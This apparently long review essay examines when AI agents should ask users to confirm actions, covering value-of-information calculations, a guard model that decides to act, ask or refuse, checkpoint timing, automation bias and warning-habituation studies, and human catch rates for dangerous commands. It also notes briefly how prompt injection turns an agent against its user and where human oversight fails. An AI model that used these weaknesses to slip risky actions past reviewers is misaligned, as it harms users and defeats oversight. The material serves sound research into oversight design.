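The expected value of perfect information is the most that any question could be worth. It is the average value of choosing with full knowledge of what the user wants, minus the value of the best choice without that knowledge. For the €20 payment, choosing with full knowledge is worth €19.60 on average and the best choice without it is worth €9.60, a difference of €10. No question about this payment is therefore worth asking if the interruption is worse for the user than losing €10. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) credits Rao and Daumé with using this quantity in 2018 to rank clarification questions.

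The request "Clean up old branches" shows how the ranking works, again with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the user means only the local copies and a 30 per cent chance that they mean the server's too. Wrongly deleting the server's branches would cost €500, while wrongly leaving them would cost €10, because the user would have to ask again. If the agent does not ask, it should delete only the local copies, at an expected loss of 0.3 × €10 = €3. A question that settled the matter would remove that expected loss, so at a cost of €2 it would just be worth asking.

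Now suppose the agent also can't tell whether "old" means one month or three, that both are equally likely, and that a wrong guess costs €1. Settling this is worth only €0.50, even though the agent is more uncertain about it than about the server. The €500 loss barely affects either figure, because the agent has a cautious option that avoids it. Horvitz also recommended doing less but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not determine the time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing an hour.

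Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping. They compared it with several alternatives, including a rule that keeps asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In guessing tasks where a correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correctly guessed animal, it scored 5.01 when each question deducted 0.05 points, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. When each question deducted 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the 0 an agent would have scored by never asking.

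The result when the penalty for asking is high shows how much the method depends on its inputs. The model has to estimate its own uncertainty, and its estimates were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for animals. Dong and colleagues also apply the same penalty to every question, though they admit that real mental effort is unlikely to be constant. The questions in their experiments only clarify tasks, and no task involves an attacker or a user who approves without reading.

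### Safety Sentry: act, ask or refuse

Applying the rule directly would require an agent to estimate p, L, B and the rest at every step, and nobody has reliable values for them. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) instead trains a guard model to imitate labelled decisions. The guard is a small language model, with about 4 billion parameters, that reviews each action before the agent carries it out.

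1. The guard receives the user's task, the kind of application, the earlier steps and their results, the proposed action, and a note about the user's preferences if there is one.
2. It writes a short piece of reasoning and then one of three decisions: execute, ask or refuse. It adds a reason and, if it asks, a question for the user.
3. A fixed rule reads the probabilities that the guard gave to the three decisions, E, A and R, and determines what happens.

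If R is at least as large as both E and A, the system refuses. Otherwise it sets R aside and calculates

q = E / (E + A).

The system executes the action if q is at least τ, a threshold the operator sets, and otherwise asks the user. For an action with E = 0.60, A = 0.30 and R = 0.10, q is 0.67. At τ = 0.68 the system therefore asks, even though the guard gave "execute" twice the probability of "ask". Raising τ produces more prompts. Changing τ never affects refusals, so an operator who lowers it to reduce interruptions cannot accidentally switch off the protection against clearly harmful actions.

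The formula has a weakness when R is only slightly below E. For example, if E = 0.44, A = 0.15 and R = 0.41, q is about 0.75 and the action runs without a prompt. Under the expected-value rule, the 41 per cent probability that the guard gave to "refuse" would be a strong reason at least to ask. Chen and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

Chen and colleagues' data consist of 9,203 steps, 7,767 for training and 1,436 for testing. About half come from agents working in real office software, such as a ticketing system and a password manager, that the researchers ran themselves and filled with made-up content. The rest come from five existing benchmarks. Two language models labelled every step according to a list of fourteen patterns. For example, the guard should allow a search or a single limited edit, ask the user about a payment with no amount or a request that someone else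 supposedly approved, and refuse steps that would leak data or destroy audit records. The researchers resolved disagreements between the two models and checked the whole test set, where they report 92 per cent human agreement.

They measured the over-ask rate, which is the share of steps labelled "execute" for which the guard asks the user, and the under-ask rate, which is the share of steps labelled "ask" that the guard executes.

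| Guard | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.52% | 14.75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.33% | 27.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.70% | 57.79% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the base model before training | 22.99% | 47.04% |

DeepSeek-V3 interrupts the user less often than Safety Sentry, but only because it runs more than half of the actions it should have asked the user about. Safety Sentry also refused 92.68 per cent of the steps labelled "refuse", compared with 82.11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

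The comparison favours Safety Sentry, which learned from thousands of examples labelled using the same list of patterns as the test, while the other models had only a written prompt. Part of its lead therefore comes from learning the labellers' habits. On an email service that the researchers excluded from training, Safety Sentry's over-ask rate rose to 16.49 per cent and its under-ask rate to 7.69 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 had a lower over-ask rate there, at 11.54 per cent, but a higher under-ask rate, at 20.51 per cent.

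The low under-ask rate may also be partly due to the particular training run. A separate run of the same design, made to test a technical choice, under-asked in 16.03 per cent of cases. The threshold is less of a concern, because although Chen and colleagues chose 0.68 by looking at the test results, which tends to make a system look better than it is, they got 0.65 and nearly the same error rates when they chose it on separate data.

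The labels are harder to defend as a standard, because they record what two models and three researchers thought a user should be asked. No user said whether they would have wanted the prompt. Turan's experiment suggests how much such judgements can vary. Three language-model reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled the same 125 actions and agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. Chen and colleagues allow for some of this variation by letting the note about the user change the correct label. On pairs of steps where the note did so, Safety Sentry was right 87.0 per cent of the time with the note present, and Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56.5 per cent of the time.

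An over-ask rate of 5 per cent can also produce more prompts than one might expect. In the test set, 38 per cent of steps should run and 34 per cent should go to the user, but an agent doing routine work may meet far fewer doubtful steps. If 980 of 1,000 steps should run and 20 should go to the user, a guard with Safety Sentry's error rates would produce about 49 needless prompts and at most 19 useful ones. The user would then learn from nearly three-quarters of the prompts that approving is safe.

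Operators cannot calculate the threshold τ from just the loss, the catch rate and the burden of a prompt. They would also need the probability that the user wants the action, and q only estimates whether the labellers would have written "execute" rather than "ask". Chen and colleagues accept that operators will have to find a suitable τ by trial. In their tests, the value that best balanced the two errors ranged from 0.38 for the ticketing system to 0.78 for the password manager.

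### When to check during a long task

Safety Sentry assesses steps one at a time, before they happen. In a long task, the agent can also run several steps and then have the user check them together. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how to time these checks. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks. Participants checked every step of the first task but confirmed only the final result of the other four, and seven of the eight disliked confirming only at the end. When the result was wrong, they typically searched from the beginning for the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

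Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time this takes. It assumes that each step has a known chance of success and that one mistake spoils all later steps. Suppose the user last verified step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from i to the end of the task, T(i, j), is the sum of three parts:

- the time to check the work at j
- the chance that steps i + 1 to j are all correct, multiplied by the best expected time from j onwards
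- for each step m that could be the first mistake, the chance that it is, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo steps m to j and then finish the task from the last correct step

A program calculates when to check by working backwards from the final step, which is always checked, and storing the best next checkpoint for every position. In one five-step example, the steps succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and every check, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5, because the last two steps are reliable enough to check together.

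Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end, and the same part of the task went wrong both times. The average time was 228.86 seconds with the checkpoints and 264.70 seconds with the single check, a difference of 13.54 per cent. Participants checked more often with the checkpoints, but each check took 38 per cent less time because there was less to review. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred the single check and 2 had no preference.

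Nearly all of the time saved came from early mistakes, where checkpoints cut the time by about 29 per cent. They cut it by about 2 per cent for mistakes in the middle and increased it by 4.5 per cent for late ones, because the user had by then stopped to approve work that was fine. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues set for each step, an agent would complete only about a third of the tasks without a mistake, and every timed comparison included a mistake. Checkpoints would save less time with an agent that usually gets everything right, and they only add time to a run with no mistakes.

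The study supports checking partway through over checking only at the end. It does not show that the model's checkpoints beat simpler ones, such as a check every four steps, because Zhou and colleagues compared those policies only in simulation. They also assume in their model that a user who checks will always notice a mistake, but participants in their formative study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

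Time is the only loss in the model. This suits filling a shopping basket, which the agent can redo. But if the agent has already sent an email to the wrong person, a check two steps later comes too late, even if that timing saves the most time. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. Their scheduler could use existing controls for this, such as those in Magentic-UI, which let users approve specific steps.

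### Can the action be undone?

Designers who cannot estimate L for every action often use reversibility instead. Bhatia and Neuman, for example, propose tying an agent's caution to whether an action can be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests marking confirmation prompts green for actions that the user can easily undo, yellow for those that are hard to undo and red for irreversible ones. Products tend to use broader measures of impact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines high-risk operations.

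Reversibility is a sensible guide to when to interrupt, because users lose less from a mistake they can undo. If the user can restore a deleted file, they lose a minute or two instead of the file. Acting can also show the agent what the user wanted, since it sees their reaction. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by giving each action a value for what the agent could achieve after the user corrects it. When an action is reversible, correcting a draft may take the user less effort than answering questions beforehand.

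But someone has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone. Let s be the chance of that and u the cost of undoing the action. The expected loss from an unwanted action is then

s·u + (1 − s)·L.

In the payment example, suppose that undoing an unwanted payment costs €10. If the user notices 95 per cent of the time, the expected loss from an unwanted payment falls from €500 to €34.50. Multiplied by p = 0.02, that is €0.69, so a €2 prompt is not worth showing even to a perfect reviewer. If the user notices only half the time, the expected loss is €255, and the prompt is worth €3.10 after subtracting its cost. The user must also notice in time, so a recycle bin that empties after 30 days offers little protection for a file that its owner opens once a year.

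Asking before every irreversible action can produce too many prompts. Most emails cannot be unsent, but if an agent asked before sending every "thanks, received", its user would soon approve prompts without reading them. Safety Sentry's list of patterns requires a prompt for an irreversible action only if it is also consequential, such as sending a message to a whole organisation, making a large payment or closing an account.

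Waiting for an answer can also have irreversible consequences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause if the user does not respond, which is safe when nothing changes in the meantime. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, the applicant whose agent withheld the data lost the flat and the deposit. A traveller who answers a prompt two hours late may likewise lose the last seat. The simple rule's assumption that refusing is worth 0 fails in such cases, and the chance of losing the opportunity has to count against asking.

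Reversibility is most misleading as a criterion when an action discloses information. An agent that shares a folder by public link can withdraw the link with one click, but anyone who opened the folder in the meantime still has what they read. Safety Sentry therefore lists public sharing as irreversible, whatever the settings allow. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, but it gives the agent the contents, and an injected instruction may later make the agent send them elsewhere.

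Even a correct label of "irreversible" doesn't show whether a disclosure would be harmful. Ana's and Ben's agents would each send an email that nobody could take back, but mentioning the job interview would harm only Ana.

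## What has research on human oversight of automated decisions found?

Whether a confirmation prompt is worth showing depends on how often users approve unwanted actions and reject wanted ones. Researchers studied both mistakes long before AI agents existed, in people who ran chemical plants, flew automated aircraft or used risk scores in court.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers often automate routine work because they consider the operator unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

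Automation makes both taking over and monitoring harder. Operators who rarely control the process lose the skill, and they have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for the current state of the plant, which manual operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to get. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

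A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator can tell which of the computer's decisions to accept.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and claims that overseeing a system weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. This is plausible for a developer who approves shell commands and no longer writes any, but less so for Ana, who does not need practice to know that her job search is a secret.

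### Levels of automation

Another idea from this period is that automation comes in degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used a ten-level scale based on work by Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the person. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

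A confirmation prompt is level 5. Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. Suppose an agent proposes to forward six urgent emails to a colleague. The user approves the choice of action, but the agent has already read the inbox and decided which emails are urgent, with almost no human involvement. If it overlooked a seventh urgent email or misread one of the six, the user may not be able to tell from the prompt.

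### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a classic experiment that measured this bias in 80 students using a simple flight simulator. Skitka and two colleagues published the experiment in 1999.

The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Over eight trials they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and which button to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

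The aid failed in two ways. It stayed silent during six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. These are omission errors, where someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Following such an instruction is a commission error. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions, and 23.1 per cent of students followed all six. Aviation Today (2000) reported the same results as percentages. The omission rate was 41 per cent with the aid and 3 per cent without it, and the commission rate was 65 per cent.

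Excessive faith in the aid does not explain this, because the students underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the actual figure was 94 per cent, and they still mostly followed its instructions.

Even so, the students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They did better on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and worse on the 12 that it did not. Given Skitka's averages, the aid was worth having only if a mistake on one of those 12 events did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88. An agent's rare mistakes can be far more harmful than that, as when it deletes the only copy of a file.

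The participants were students with nothing at stake, but professionals made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Afterwards they said that such a warning, without other signs, was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Does review correct the errors of current AI?

Later experiments tested AI advice instead of a cockpit aid. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Few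 hospitals would tolerate an AI that is wrong in 12 cases out of 40, so the study does not show how often radiologists would receive bad advice in practice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared how people treated right and wrong advice from a model on 122 questions. The model had low confidence on these questions, which are the kind that a system would pass to a person. When the model was right, 77.0 per cent of participants adopted its suggestion, and when it was wrong, 61.0 per cent still did.

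In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right in 75 per cent of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent, or 30.5 per cent in total. Assuming they always reached the right answer after overriding wrong advice, they were right in 63.9 per cent of trials. They would have been right in 75 per cent if they had accepted all the advice.

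Those figures give a catch rate of 39 per cent and a mistaken rejection rate of 28 per cent. In the earlier payment example, with a 2 per cent chance that the payment is unwanted, a benefit of €20 and a possible loss of €500, the prompt would be worth about −€3.56 if the user had those rates. Catching unwanted payments would save €3.88, but mistaken rejections would cost €5.44 and the interruption another €2. A real user would probably reject far fewer payments that they had asked for, which is one reason not to apply the figures directly to payments.

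People do not always follow wrong advice so readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) had people from the United States Military Academy and the general public identify something themselves before they saw the AI's answer. They switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 per cent of cases in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other, and both groups more often discounted correct advice. Having to commit to an answer first may have protected them. The experiment could not detect omission errors, because the AI always gave an answer.

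A doctor checking an AI-drafted message to a patient may be the closest case to a user answering an agent's confirmation prompt, since in practice the message goes out in the doctor's name. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted in such drafts, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

Together, the experiments suggest that people catch well below 100 per cent of automated errors, but they do not support a single catch rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more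 favourable view of AI. An agent's confirmation prompt also usually makes accepting easier than checking, because approving takes one click and finding out whether to approve can take several minutes.

### Green's case against relying on a human reviewer

Many laws treat human review as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and documents about particular tools. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials can depart from the algorithm, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful".

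Green first objects that the evidence does not support any of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Discretion helps only if people override the right decisions, but American judges have often used theirs to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Policies that require meaningful review tend to rely on explanations of the algorithm's output, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

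Green's second objection is that requiring oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame for it. When police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible, since they chose to use it. He adds that oversight policies would shift responsibility this way even if the reviewers were reliable.

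Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why they need an algorithm and provide evidence that any proposed human review works. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

Some reviewers do catch errors. Green himself cites De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine on average can still be useful if they have information it lacks, because they can catch errors in the cases where that information matters.

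Another reply is that better design can make human review effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe a method in which the machine offers a set of answers with a chosen probability of including the right one. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This improved accuracy on certain tasks. They also suggest letting people decide for themselves before seeing the machine's answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted, although Skitka's students had also been warned.

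Green accepts that design can help somewhat, but he doubts that it can remove the problem, because judging a prediction can be harder than making one, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He disagrees with Sterz and colleagues less than it seems. They warn against discarding the benefits of human oversight along with its flaws, but his proposal would keep human review wherever evidence supports it. His claim that people "are unable" to oversee algorithms is too strong, given the Allegheny result. His demand for evidence is harder to answer, and it applies equally to a company that counts a confirmation prompt as a safeguard.

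### One click, tested against four conditions

Sterz and colleagues propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, and the agent shows them a command that would delete 14 branches from a shared server, with buttons to approve or reject it.

Causal power means the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The reject button seems to provide this, as long as it works and the agent doesn't then delete the branches by another route. Sterz and colleagues call a button that changes nothing a "pseudo-option". Even with a working reject button, a user who wants to delete nine branches and keep five can't do so with the two buttons. Neither button can undo damage already done by an earlier step.

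Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including the risk and how to avert it. The user may not know whether a colleague still needs one of the branches, and can't find out from a list of 14 names. One-click approval does worst on this condition because the click requires no knowledge, and the system records the same approval whether the user checked every branch or read nothing.

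Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and follow through with it, which includes staying attentive to the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Research on repeated prompts suggests that a user may have enough self-control at the first prompt of the day but lose it by the fortieth.

Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while taking other people's interests into account. The user doesn't want to harm a colleague but does want the task finished. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who must both recruit the best candidates and check the hiring software for unfairness. An agent's user always has both roles, since they set the task and then review how the agent does it.

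The click therefore guarantees that the user has some causal power, but whether the other three conditions are met depends on the user and the circumstances. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. On that view, a user who had no way of knowing whose branches they were deleting is not responsible for the loss, even if the log records their approval. They caution that this is not a legal definition, and a court or an employer may well treat the click as consent.

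Overseers seem to sense whether they have a meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in an experiment that ended in a drone crash, overseers without such a choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is among the best-known laws on the subject. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, the overseers must be able to:

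- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

According to *Beyond Automation*, Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

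Sterz and colleagues match most of this list to their own conditions, but they find little in it about intentions and nothing about understanding the system's inputs. The item on automation bias looks weak given the evidence, since Skitka's students knew that the aid could be wrong and this knowledge helped them little.

These duties do not apply yet. Most of them were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

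Many personal agents will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, and its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing, but not booking a flight or tidying a folder. An agent sold to employers for ranking job applicants would be on the list, but the status of a general-purpose agent that an employer uses for the same task is less clear. The Act also does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so a traveller would have no duty to train themselves to supervise a booking agent.

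### An action in the user's own name

A judge who sees a risk score is deciding about someone else, and whether the defendant reoffends does not depend on what the judge believes. But when an agent asks Ana whether it may mention her interview, her answer determines the right action. She therefore does not face what Bainbridge called an impossible task, checking a computer's decisions when the computer is used because human judgement is inadequate. She does face it when the agent asks about a question of fact, such as whether a package contains malicious code.

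An agent's user also often has an easier task, because rejecting a suspicious payment prevents the loss even if the user doesn't know what the agent should have done. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by contrast, participants had to find the right answer themselves, and those who rejected a wrong suggestion found it only 28.9 per cent of the time. But an agent's user may face an attacker, which the classic reviewer seldom did. A faulty cockpit aid errs at random, whereas someone who plants instructions in a web page can choose a request that looks routine.

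The findings about attention apply more directly to agents. An agent that prompts only for risky steps resembles Skitka's aid, and its user may learn to treat the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong. If the agent then failed to prompt for a risky step, the user would not be watching for it either. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* and found that participants overlooked small but important errors in an agent's record of its steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

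People might be more careful than these participants were if their own money or reputation were at risk, but the experiments provide little evidence about that. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. In these tasks, the experimenter decides beforehand which answers are wrong, which nobody can do when the right answer depends on what a participant wants done with their own email.

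## How well do people review repeated confirmation prompts?

A developer who works with a coding agent all day may answer dozens or even hundreds of confirmation prompts, nearly all of them for harmless actions. Besides the approval fatigue described earlier, this can cause habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message the more often they see it. Habituation happens without any decision, whereas a person with approval fatigue may have reasonably concluded that the hundredth prompt is not worth reading. Researchers studied both effects on phones and in web browsers years before agents existed.

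### Phone permissions and browser warnings

In 2011, people installing an Android app saw a list of what the app could do, and could either accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users, and 17.5 per cent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 25 people install apps on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 24 whose attention they could score, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew about the list, and ten didn't know it was there.

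Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they had stopped reading it. Permission warnings appeared for about 90 per cent of apps, so a warning was not a sign of anything unusual. One participant had worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped caring.

Many people who read the list of permissions would have misunderstood it. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what particular permissions allowed. But a fifth of the people in the laboratory study could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions, so the list did protect some users.

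In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used data from Chrome and Firefox to measure how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past 9 to 23 per cent of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the type of warning. When the browser warned that it could not confirm a website's identity, users continued past 33.0 per cent of warnings in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome.

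False alarms may explain part of the difference. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas many identity warnings came from harmless but badly configured sites. Chrome users ignored identity warnings twice as often as Firefox users, which false alarms can't explain. Firefox required three clicks to continue and by default did not warn about the same site again, while Chrome required one click and repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt also found evidence that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often.

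These figures describe older designs, since Android has moved its sensitive permissions to runtime and Chrome has redesigned its identity warning. But an agent's confirmation prompt resembles the old Chrome warning in that it appears often, takes one click to dismiss and usually concerns something harmless. Unlike the browser warnings, which had the advantage of advising people to turn back, an agent's prompt typically just asks for permission to continue.

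### Habituation in the brain and in daily use

Brain imaging suggests that people start to habituate to warnings almost immediately. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the effect over a working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for about half an hour a day and rated the severity of warnings, each of which appeared four times a day. An eye tracker showed that their gaze settled on parts of each warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. The researchers added new images every day to check whether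 tiredness explained the decline.

Those ratings had no consequences, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. For 15 weekdays, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on this list before they started.

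Students rejected 87 per cent of risky apps at the beginning of the study and 64 per cent at the end. The rate fell to 55 per cent among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76 per cent among those whose warnings changed in appearance.

The students had unusually good conditions for careful review. They knew exactly what to look for, saw fewer than five warnings a day, and could easily choose another app. An agent's user may see ten times as many prompts, has no list of forbidden actions, and delays their own work by rejecting a prompt.

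In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people repeatedly dismissed the same dialog before its message changed. Only 14 per cent noticed the change at once. In a follow-up that varied how often people saw the dialog, more exposure cut the share who noticed to a third.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had got used to unimportant notifications also paid less attention to security warnings, particularly when the two looked alike. This is a problem for an agent that uses the same confirmation box for every request, because a request to delete a database then looks much like a request to list a folder.

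### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled study of how people answer an agent's prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who believed the study was about coding. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

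Anthropic reports that the testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, while its automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed, so in this study a person would have added little as a second check after auto mode.

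Early in a session, testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5 per cent, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people and don't show whether any individual got worse. Anthropic did not report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the command was random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue would explain only part of the difference.

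Fatigue also can't explain the low rate at the beginning. Even 17 per cent is below the 20 per cent that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer, which is also the rate that made a prompt worth showing in the earlier payment example.

The 13.6 per cent catch rate may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It has not published the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also describes the participants as professional testers in the text but as paid developers in a chart. This matters because someone who rarely uses a shell may not recognise a destructive command even after reading it carefully.

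The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and research on browser warnings suggests that this makes people less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 laboratory study in which 53 per cent of participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 per cent of those using their own passwords did. In another study they review, more than 40 per cent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced their decision to continue past a warning. Developers working on their own projects would therefore probably catch more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, but even if they caught three times as many, they would still miss most of them.

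Anthropic reported results only for dangerous commands. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all, so a full comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that the testers and auto mode blocked. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

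### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the figure was 97 per cent by August. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence of how well people review confirmation prompts. If 1 per cent of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent, and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100 per cent. Suppose that 10,000 prompts include 100 for bad actions. One group of users rejects all 100, along with 200 harmless actions that they would rather do differently. Another group rejects 14 of the bad actions and 286 harmless ones. Both groups approve 97 per cent of the prompts, but the second group approves 86 bad actions.

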